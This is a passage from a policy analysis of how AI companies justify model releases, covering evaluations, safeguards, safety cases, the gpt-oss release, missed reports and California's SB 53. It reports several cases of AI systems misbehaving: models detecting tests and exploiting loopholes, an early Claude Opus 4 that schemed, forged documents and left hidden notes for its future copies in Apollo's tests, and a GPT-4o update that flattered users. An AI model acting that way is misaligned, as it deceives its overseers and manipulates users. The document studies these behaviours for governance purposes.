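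Better elicitation may not help if the model behaves differently when someone is testing it. MIRI mentioned an early sign of this in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which appeared to detect that it was being tested. By late 2026, according to Tse and colleagues, leading models increasingly distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in tests.

Stein-Perlman's *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) says that developers should publish test results to provide evidence for their safety claims and to let outsiders examine their methods. Its main complaint was that companies published results but mostly didn't explain why those results indicated safety. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create biological threats. Its o3 model did well on all four of the biology tests OpenAI published, and matched or beat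 human experts on three. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that o3 was below the High threshold, without saying what result would have put it above.

He had similar objections to other cards. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests to support its claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous knowledge of weapons, but did not compare them with human scores. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 4 below its thresholds of concern, but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds for individual tests meant. For an earlier model, Anthropic had written that one biology test could no longer rule out danger because it had become too easy. It used the test again for Claude 4 without mentioning this.

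This criticism is strong because anyone can check it against the cards. It does not show that the models were dangerous, and a company might have good reasons that it keeps private. But a card cannot justify a release to outsiders with reasons it leaves out. Stein-Perlman asked companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which would take little work compared with running better tests.

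He also did not expect the test results to affect companies' safeguards or release decisions much in practice. This was a prediction, since outsiders rarely see how companies make these decisions. Nick Laing, who replied to the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was more cynical. He thought companies had no reason to publish damaging information and wrote the reports mainly to signal concern about safety, though outsiders could partly check the reports by testing the public models.

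Readers of *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* on LessWrong, another forum, offered a better defence of the companies. One argued that current tests leave out much of what real work requires, such as keeping track of a long project, so a model might beat experts on a test and still be of little use to an attacker. High thresholds would then be reasonable. The same reader still thought Anthropic should explain its reasoning, and could not see why, on this argument, one of its new models would be dangerous and the other safe. None of the replies was an official company response.

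### Arguments that rely on safeguards

In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman (2025) describes how the four companies he followed most closely changed their argument within three months of his first post. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities. OpenAI said the same about ChatGPT Agent in July. In August, OpenAI said it about GPT-5, Google DeepMind about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and Elon Musk's xAI about Grok 4. All four companies released their models anyway, arguing that safeguards would stop extremists from using the models to make weapons.

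This argument was more candid because companies no longer had to interpret high test scores as evidence of weakness, but it required two kinds of evidence. The first concerns people who use the model through the company's service, where companies mainly rely on classifiers, separate models that read a conversation and block dangerous answers. Stein-Perlman judged that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence that their classifiers were hard to get around, though he was unsure whether they were always switched on. Google DeepMind published almost nothing about its safeguards. xAI reported that Grok 4 refused nearly all harmful requests, but Stein-Perlman noted that it did not refuse direct questions about making a nerve agent.

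The second kind of evidence concerns theft. A filter on a company's website doesn't restrict someone who has stolen the model's weights. Anthropic said it was well protected against organised criminals, but its standard excluded employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that run the model. Stein-Perlman thought this exclusion covered many people, and that hackers could often break in through their accounts. xAI claimed, without giving evidence, that it was protected against thieves not backed by a state. Companies also said little about what would happen if a government stole a model and the weights later spread to less skilled people.

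### Safety cases

Several of these gaps would be easier to notice in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case combines claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. It divides one main claim into smaller ones until there is evidence for each.

Suppose a developer has a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon if it had no safeguards. The developer wants to offer it as a hosted service for six months. Its main claim is that during this time the service will not give novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. A short safety case, with invented evidence, might look like this:

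| Supporting claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The filters keep novices from getting the answers they need | The filters stopped 99% of dangerous requests from outside testers | A weapon requires about ten dangerous answers, so a novice would almost never get them all |
| The developer stops people who keep trying | In a trial, staff closed 47 of 50 suspicious accounts within a day | Real attackers would behave like those in the trial and need longer than a day |
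| Novices cannot get a copy without filters | A security firm failed to steal the weights in two months | Novices are less skilled than the firm |

A reviewer can now object to a particular step. Someone who finds a wording that gets past the filters once can probably use it ten times, so the first argument fails even if the 99% is accurate. Ten dangerous requests in a row would get through only about once in a hundred billion billion tries if each request's chance were independent of the others. In the third row, a skilled thief might steal the weights and publish them, and novices could then download them. The developer would need more evidence, better safeguards or a narrower main claim, for example one limited to a few hundred approved users.

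The best reason to use safety cases in release decisions is that, if the developer writes one before deciding, a claim the developer cannot support becomes a reason to delay or restrict the release. The people who decide can see which results their decision depends on, and the developer has to prove that the model is safe instead of waiting for others to prove that it is dangerous. The developer can also replace a test that has become too easy. Because the claim covers a limited period, the developer has to review it when someone finds a way around the filters.

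According to Ziosi and colleagues, people in government, industry and research have recommended safety cases for arguing that a release is safe. Some researchers want a developer to argue that the chance of its system causing a catastrophe stays below an agreed limit while the system is in use. By 2025 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included safety cases in their frameworks for particular risks. But engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies whose failures they understood well, and there was still little guidance on how to use AI test results in them. Stein-Perlman did not consider even Anthropic's and OpenAI's best accounts of their safeguards in 2025 to be complete safety cases.

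### The release of gpt-oss

OpenAI gave unusually detailed reasons for releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company returned to the older name "model card" because other people would build systems around these models and choose their own safeguards.

Because it was releasing open weights, OpenAI could not argue that its safeguards would contain a dangerous model. It first checked that gpt-oss-120b in its ordinary form was below the High threshold in all three areas its framework covers: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. It then asked two further questions:

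1. Could attackers train the model further until it reached High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity?
2. Would the release significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models?

The first question is about absolute ability and the second about marginal risk. To answer them, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how its researchers trained private copies to stop refusing requests and to do better at biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch.

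OpenAI compared the specially trained versions with o3, a hosted model it had already rated below High. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the version trained for biology beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two performed about equally on average. The version trained for hacking scored below o3, and none of the models could complete a simulated attack on a computer network unaided.

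The comparison with human experts was less clear. The model card gives these results for four biology tests:

| What the test measures | Human score used for comparison | Result for all the AI models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 40% (average) | Above |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 63% (80th percentile of experts) | Above |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median of experts) | Below |
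| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile of experts) | Below |

According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a committee of its board. The group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after the extra training. The model card emphasises the model's weakness at finding errors in complex procedures, and notes that a text-only model is less useful in laboratory work that depends on images.

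The weakest part of this argument is its reliance on o3. OpenAI reasoned that gpt-oss was generally less capable than o3, and that o3 was below the threshold. But Stein-Perlman had complained two months earlier that OpenAI had not explained o3's rating. METR observed that o3 had beaten the expert scores in three of four biology tests, so the rating depended heavily on the test with published procedures. If OpenAI had rated o3 too leniently, it could still add safeguards to that model, but not to copies of gpt-oss that people had already downloaded.

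To answer the second question, OpenAI initially compared gpt-oss mainly with one open model, DeepSeek R1-0528. SecureBio found that the specially trained gpt-oss generally did better, by about three to five points according to Wallace and colleagues. The case for release became stronger within a few weeks, when two more Chinese open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the assessment. OpenAI added them to the comparison and found that, on most tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. It concluded that the release was unlikely to advance open models' biological capabilities significantly.

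The comparison was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI gave only its own model the extra training and the rival models could probably have done better with it. But on the test with unpublished procedures, gpt-oss was clearly ahead of them even without extra training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability, and listed reasons their tests might understate the danger, including limited training data and simple tools.

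Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model". Few developers have connected particular evidence to a release so directly. They did not specify how much the results counted, and they noted that OpenAI also considers threats, safeguards and other matters when it decides. OpenAI did not publish what result would have led it to keep the weights private. Testing also seems to have affected the release date, since Sam Altman had announced in July that OpenAI was postponing the release to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas.

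### What METR reviewed

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review how it had simulated an attacker. It gave them an early draft of the paper and details of its methods, and answered their questions. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. For example, it added a test of laboratory errors that the model could not have seen during training. Outsiders had therefore read the draft in time to change the work, as supporters of impact statements hope, but the resulting changes were to the tests and the reporting.

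METR made 17 of the recommendations and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six most urgent ones. It considered the sixth, a request for clear criteria for High capability, only partly met. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Without this information, an outsider could check whether OpenAI had tested the model well, but not whether the results were good enough.

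The review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider what might happen if, for instance, a biology company with more resources retrained the model extensively and published the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its account. METR removed a comparison between the early draft and the published paper at OpenAI's request, but did not change its conclusions. METR's participation is good evidence that the tests improved, but it does not mean that METR endorsed the release.

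### The dispute over marginal risk

When OpenAI asked about other open models, it took a side in a dispute that had been going on since 2023. Kapoor and colleagues argue that marginal risk is the right measure for open models, because researchers without a baseline can blame a model for dangers that already exist. Their main example is an October 2023 study in which MIT researchers examined what a would-be attacker could learn about pandemic viruses from an open model. The researchers recommended preventing the spread of model weights, but they did not compare the model with the internet. When the research institute RAND and OpenAI made such comparisons, they found that people with language models were not significantly better at finding the information an attacker would need than people with the internet alone.

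If governments had followed the MIT recommendation, they would have given up benefits of open models, such as letting a hospital process records on its own computers and letting researchers examine a model's internals. But the marginal approach does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues also allow a hosted release as the baseline, so a developer can ask how much danger publishing the weights would add compared with offering an API.

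Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, weigh the risks and benefits of a release and compare it with safer alternatives. They accept that openness had been beneficial for most software and AI until then, but expect that some future models will be too dangerous to open, at least at first. Publishing the code of ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers, because many people can find and fix flaws. They expect this advantage to shrink for highly capable models, because the flaws are harder to fix and users may never install the fixes. Developers could instead give researchers special access or release in stages, and open the weights later if society becomes better prepared.

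MIRI wanted a stricter rule, that developers should release weights only if they can be confident that doing so will not cause significant harm. To test this, people would try to use the model for dangerous tasks after every feasible improvement to its abilities. If the model gave them meaningful help, the developer should keep the weights private.

The two sides disagreed more about who should bear the burden of proof than about the models of the time. MIRI thought the systems of early 2024 were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, and Seger and colleagues were also unworried about most existing models. When Kapoor and colleagues found a study incomplete, they concluded that it had not shown any increase in risk, which in practice leaves critics to make the case against a release. MIRI's rule puts the burden on the developer instead. That seems more appropriate for an irreversible decision,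 but it could also rule out every powerful open model, because MIRI believes that no existing test can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. MIRI acknowledged that outside researchers would lose some useful access, and proposed that governments support more limited forms of it.

The most serious objection to relying on marginal risk is that small increases add up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to a frog boiled in slowly heated water. Wallace and colleagues raised the same objection to their own argument, and advised developers of open models to consider absolute risk as well.

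One solution is a fixed baseline. OpenAI defines High biological capability by comparison with the tools of 2021, so the threshold doesn't rise when a rival releases a better model. OpenAI used this fixed standard for its first question about gpt-oss and a moving one for its second, and the release had to pass both. Tse and colleagues use the comparison with other models to decide how much testing a release needs. They want the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter checks for models well below that level. They caution that a comparison on the day of release cannot establish how much harm a model will do later.

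Even companies with fixed thresholds left room for marginal reasoning. In the frameworks that Stein-Perlman quoted in August 2025, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its safeguards in that situation, but only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would have to announce the change and keep its protection stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

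## Missing, late and incomplete reports, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI published its reasons for releasing gpt-oss on the same day as the weights. The developers of several other major models released in 2025 published no report, or published one weeks after release, although they had promised governments to be open about safety. Critics accused the companies of breaking these promises. The companies denied it, and the wording of the promises gave them some basis for doing so.

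### What companies had promised

In July 2023 seven companies, among them Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the US government. In the sixth, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised a public report for every significant new model release within the commitments' scope. Each report should include:

- the safety tests the company had run, including tests for dangerous capabilities where publishing them was responsible
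- limitations that affect what the model is suitable for
- the model's effects on risks to society, such as bias
- the results of adversarial testing done to judge whether the model was fit to deploy

The last item is close to a justification for release, but a company did not have to explain what result would have made a model unfit to release.

The July 2023 White House commitments covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments covered almost every major model of 2025. If it means the time of each release, a company owes a report only when its new model is the most powerful in the world. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to the signing company's own most advanced model.

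The text also sets no deadline, and its sixth commitment does not mention timing. The introduction suggests that a report is due by the day of release, because it counts publishing test results as part of the duty to make sure products are safe before the public gets them.

The second set of promises came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government announced that 16 companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, had agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. The companies also promised to be open with the public about how they were carrying out the commitments. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) quotes two exceptions to this openness. A company could withhold information that would increase risk, and it could withhold sensitive commercial information if the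 harm of revealing it was disproportionate to the benefit to society. It should still share the details with trusted parties such as its own government.

The Seoul definition of frontier AI was broader than the American one. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, it included general-purpose models that match the most advanced ones as well as those that exceed them. The companies promised to be open about their practices, but did not specifically promise a report on each model. Google and OpenAI signed both sets of commitments, while xAI signed only the Seoul set.

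### Three disputed releases

| Model | Released in 2025 | What the developer published | Its answer to critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March | A short model card on 16 April and a technical report in June | The first release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | No system card, but some safety results on a web page in May | The model was not at the frontier |
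| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | A model card on 20 August | A safety adviser said that xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

Google introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model, and by many accounts it was the best in the world at the time. The newsletter Transformer called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". Two weeks after the launch, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the missing report as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits.

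Google's defence was that it writes technical reports only for models that have moved beyond the experimental stage, according to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025). However, the White House commitment applies to public releases, with no exception for experiments, and members of the public were already using the model. Under Google's policy, a model that never leaves the experimental stage would never get a full report. Gemini 2.0 Pro came out only as an experimental model, according to a footnote in *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's list of its cards.

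Experts still criticized the card that Google published after three weeks. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) report that an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". Experts quoted by Gülen found too little in it to assess the model's risks. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report once the whole 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities, one of them "coming soon". The technical report appeared in June, 12 weeks after the first release.

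In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the late report. The company told Fortune (2025) that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. According to MIT's AI Agent Index, Google had also concluded from its own tests that the model had not crossed the company's thresholds for autonomy or for the kind of reasoning that could help a model evade human control. So the late report gave no sign that Google should have held the model back. But nobody outside the company could have known this in March, and Google could have published its conclusion then if it had already reached it.

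OpenAI released GPT-4.1 through its API without a system card and told TechCrunch that it would not publish one, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. This justification is stronger than Google's. OpenAI already sold models that reasoned better, so under the moving interpretation of the White House wording it did not have to publish a report. Under the fixed interpretation it did, because GPT-4.1 was clearly more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI had also published a system card for GPT-4.5 in February, and it told developers that GPT-4.1 matched or outperformed that model in many respects and would replace it in the API.

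Models that are not the most capable can also have new faults. Within ten days of GPT-4.1's release, Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, reported that after further training on insecure code, it gave malicious answers substantially more often than GPT-4o. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, it opened a web page with safety results for its models, including how often they produced forbidden content. OpenAI's head of safety systems argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was less intelligent than o3. This is a reasonable case for a shorter report, but the company made it only after people had been building products on the model for a month.

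xAI could not use the same defence for Grok 4, which it presented as the most intelligent model in the world. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of any report reckless. Both worked for competitors, but their complaint was easy to check, because xAI had published no safety results. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. He did not give the results.

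xAI first acknowledged Grok 4's possible biological dangers and described its safeguards in a model card published six weeks after the model's release. Until then, outsiders could not judge either. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, and the Seoul commitments did not specify a report for each model. Critics could therefore show more easily that xAI had ignored the industry's custom than that it had broken a particular promise.

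### When testers had doubts

Even if these reports had appeared on time, they would not have shown whether the tests in them influenced the release. Three other cases from 2025 provide better evidence on this question.

Anthropic published a system card of about 120 pages with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. According to the card, the company had given an early version to Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive people. Apollo told the model to pursue a goal strongly and put it in situations where deception would help. The early version schemed more than any other model Apollo had studied. It forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading code, though Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release this version, even to its own staff.

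Anthropic did not release that version to the public. It attributed most of the behaviour to the model's readiness to obey harmful instructions, a fault it was also finding in its own tests, and reduced this with further training. Anthropic changed the model after Apollo objected and before releasing it, which is consistent with the idea that outside testing can change a release. But Anthropic was still training the model when Apollo tested it and would probably have corrected the fault anyway. Anthropic was confident that Apollo's figures did not apply to the final model, but it did not repeat Apollo's test, so readers of the card had to take the company's word on the most important point.

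OpenAI had less serious doubts about an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, and released it. The update reached all users on 25 April and made the model flatter them, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI published an account of what it had known before the release. The update had done well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process, and it gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions.

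The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, after users had posted many examples of its flattery. It could do so within about a day because it hosted the model. No report played any part in the withdrawal. OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision and said it would in future treat such behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence came from impressions rather than measurements. It also promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations. If OpenAI had been required to publish the testers' remarks with the update, someone might have asked why it was ignoring them, but this is speculation. The episode does show that a developer can receive a correct warning and overrule it when no written standard requires the developer to take the warning into account.

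The Chinese company DeepSeek went through a more formal review, but only after releasing its model. On 20 January it published the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step, with a paper that contained almost nothing about safety. The journal *Nature* published a revised version of the paper on 17 September, after review by eight specialists. Some of them had asked for more on safety, and the company added an account of its tests. DeepSeek rated R1 on its own as moderately safe, about level with an older version of GPT-4o, and safer when combined with the filter from its own service. It also reported that prompts designed to get around a model's refusals made unsafe answers much more common, and advised people who ran the open model to add a similar filter.

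The reviewers therefore got DeepSeek to publish what a good model card would have contained, including practical advice for users. A journal can insist on this because authors want to be published, as the NeurIPS reviewers could. But by then people had been downloading R1 for almost eight months, so even an alarming result would have come too late to affect its release.

### Measuring transparency

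These disputes concern a few prominent releases. To follow the whole industry, researchers at Stanford and other universities began the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about its most important model, giving one point for each sufficient disclosure. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions covered the data, computing power and labour behind the model, 30 covered the model itself and its release, and 36 covered its use and effects. Two researchers scored every answer independently. Companies could then contest the result or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

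The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. Nine companies appeared in both of the last two editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
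| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 |

The 17-point drop in the overall average exaggerates the change. The average for these nine companies fell by only six points, from about 55 to 49. Much of the rest of the drop came from changes in which companies were included. The 2025 edition added xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which all scored 32 or less, and left out some companies that had done well in 2024.

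Even a single company's scores are hard to compare from year to year, because the researchers rewrote the questions. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same in 2025, and many became stricter. A company could once earn a point for stating that its model generates text, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for. The researchers also changed how they collected answers. In 2023 they searched public documents, and in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which drew out information that had never been public. The share of companies that agreed to submit one fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). In 2025 the companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and those for which the researchers had to search averaged 25, a gap that partly reflects secrecy and partly the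 different ways of collecting answers.

Changes in method cannot explain some of the declines. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* lists companies that answered a question in 2024 but refused to answer it in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it trained on, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta published a technical report on Llama 2 but not on Llama 4. Mistral's decline is partly due to a change of strategy, from a main model with open weights in 2024 to one without them in 2025.

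Most of the 100 questions have little to do with whether a release was justified, so a company could gain many points by publishing its energy use and organisation chart. The answers that bear on release are more revealing. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition:

- 12 published tests of what their model could do
- 7 disclosed the level of risk at which they would act, for instance by withholding a model
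- 5 named the outside parties they had hired to assess risks
- 4 tested for risks before release and published the results with the model
- 3 published evidence on how well their safeguards worked

The four companies that published risk tests on time were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. OpenAI earned the point for o3. The index covers only one model per company, so OpenAI was not marked down for deciding not to write a card for GPT-4.1 in the same month. Companies were already disclosing more about capabilities than risks before the 2025 disputes. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), they averaged 62% for disclosing capabilities and 24% for disclosing risks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that developers of the leading models still rarely report results on standard tests of responsible AI.

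### Scoring companies against their promises

The transparency index uses standards that its researchers chose. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead judged companies by their own promises. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a passage from the text, and looked for public evidence from the 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year later than most, scored lowest with 13%.

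A company broke its commitment to publish reports if it didn't publish one for a model in scope. A low score on most of the other commitments doesn't prove a broken promise, because a company might, for example, have improved its security without telling anyone. Companies averaged 64% on the commitment to publish reports. All 16 reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some of the others, such as Palantir, hardly develop large models of their own, so the figure makes the industry look somewhat worse than it was.

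Google scored 86% for public reporting, based on evidence from 2024. However, three months after the study's cut-off date, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

The researchers often found it hard to decide what counted as keeping a promise. Two of them scored every item separately and initially disagreed on about a quarter, partly because the promises were so vague. Companies had promised to "protect children", for instance, without saying how. Some companies also rated themselves higher than the researchers did. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models, which anyone could already read.

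Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such promises, saying what they have done about each one. They also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for the largest developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. The forum may help its members comply, or the companies that joined may be those with the most staff and press attention. An earlier survey by MIT Technology Review, conducted a year after the first companies signed, used the companies' own replies and found progress on adversarial testing and watermarks, but less evidence of progress on public reporting.

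### Why reports were missing or thin

Companies rarely explained in detail why a report was missing, so the reasons have to be inferred from their general statements and the differences between them.

Cost explains little about why reports were missing, late or incomplete. A developer that has run its safety tests, as Google and xAI said they had, has already paid for the expensive part. Writer and AI21 Labs, which are much smaller than Google, came second and third after IBM in the 2025 index, though one company declined to take part because its staff were too busy. Time may matter more than money. Developers often change a model until shortly before its launch, so completing a report on the final version can mean postponing the launch while competitors release their models. This pressure would explain why Google and xAI published late rather than not at all, though neither company gave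 it as the reason.

Trade secrecy explains missing details about data and computing power better than it explains missing test results, because a competitor would learn very little about how to build Gemini from its score on a biology test. Google told the index's researchers that exact figures for computing power, combined with facts about a model's design and data, could reveal its methods to competitors and help people reverse-engineer the model. That is plausible, and companies are most secretive about data and computing power, though copyright lawsuits give them another reason to withhold information about data.

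The fear of revealing hazards can likewise justify a shorter report, but not a missing one. A company should not publish the questions and answers from a test on making weapons, and both sets of commitments allowed it to leave out dangerous details. It can still publish the score, the level it considers dangerous and its conclusion. Security is also a sensitive subject, yet eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed enough about how they protect their weights from theft to earn the point.

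Commercial incentives fit the pattern better. Companies can use a high score on a capability test to advertise a model, but publishing a risk may lead to bad press or a lawsuit. Pratt and Tanjaya studied what companies disclose about models already in use for the Partnership on AI report *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*. They identify the same tension between openness, trade secrets and the legal or market scrutiny that disclosure can bring. They add that without agreed templates and responsibilities, each organisation can say that another should report.

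Competition can also encourage disclosure. The four companies in the 2025 index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, more than twice the average of the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on part of the risk and can demand information before it signs a contract. Someone who uses a chatbot at home has no such bargaining power and probably would not switch to another because of a missing report.

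Vague promises made it easier to give in to these incentives. Google could call a public release experimental, and OpenAI could decide for itself where the frontier was. Clearer wording would have removed these defences, but it alone would not have produced the reports, because nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept their promises and there was no penalty for breaking them. Anthropic published a long card on the day of release and xAI published nothing for six weeks, although both faced the same lack of penalties. With voluntary promises, publication depended mainly on how much each company cared about openness or its reputation for it. The White House had presented the commitments as a first step, and the companies meant them to last only until regulations on the same issues came into force.

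## Laws that require developers to publish release reports, 2025 and 2026

On 29 September 2025 California enacted Senate Bill 53, the first US law aimed at the most powerful AI models. It requires their developers to publish a report with every new release. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. The European Union has its own reporting rules, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. A large developer that does not publish a required report now risks a fine as well as criticism.

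The rules contain up to four separate duties, and a developer can fulfil some of them while breaching others.

| Duty | Invented example of a breach | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| To publish a report | A company sells a new model and publishes nothing about its risks | Yes | In part: a regulator gets the full report, and the public may get a summary |
| To follow one's own policy | The policy promises outside testing before every release, and the company skips it | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for companies that sign the Code |
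| Not to mislead | The report describes a test that never took place | Yes | Yes, when answering the Commission |
| To have reasons that meet an outside standard | A regulator or court finds the remaining risk too high | No | In part: the developer must give reasons, and the Commission can challenge them |

Without an outside standard, a developer could legally release a dangerous model if it wrote a lax policy, followed it, and honestly reported the danger.

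### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a "frontier model". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the law, defines this as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Running 10^26 operations would take about four months on 10,000 chips that each perform a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second.

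Computing power is easy to count before a release, but it is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, a dangerous model could fall outside the law. The legislature anticipated this and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions.

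All frontier developers must publish what the law calls a transparency report. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies, must include more information in it.

| Every frontier developer | Large developers must also summarise |
|---|---|
| Its website and a way for people to contact it | Its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model |
| The model's release date | The results of those assessments |
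| The languages and types of output the model supports | How far outside evaluators were involved |
| Its intended uses | Other steps taken to follow the developer's safety framework |
| General restrictions or conditions on its use | |

The left column resembles a short model card without test results. The right column contains the evidence for an argument that the release is safe, but neither includes the argument itself. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that describes how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. The report on a particular model does not have to explain how the developer made that decision.

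"Catastrophic risk" is also defined narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping its developer's or user's control, or by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A developer can therefore comply without reporting on bias, the main concern of the first model cards.

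The definition also settles part of the dispute over marginal risk. It excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than another general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not a rival's model that produces them.

Developers must publish the report before or at the same time as the release, and may include it in a longer system card. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's for Grok 4 would have missed this deadline. OpenAI said it did not write a card for GPT-4.1 because the model was not at the frontier, but that would not excuse any model above the computing threshold. Google's reason, that its release was experimental, might still be accepted, because SB 53 exempts models that a company gives to others mainly for development or evaluation. A company might describe a public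 preview that way, though less convincingly once ordinary customers rely on it.

Because a developer can publish its report on launch day, readers still have no chance to object beforehand. The deadline can affect a release only modestly, by making a large developer postpone the launch or risk a penalty if its report is unfinished.

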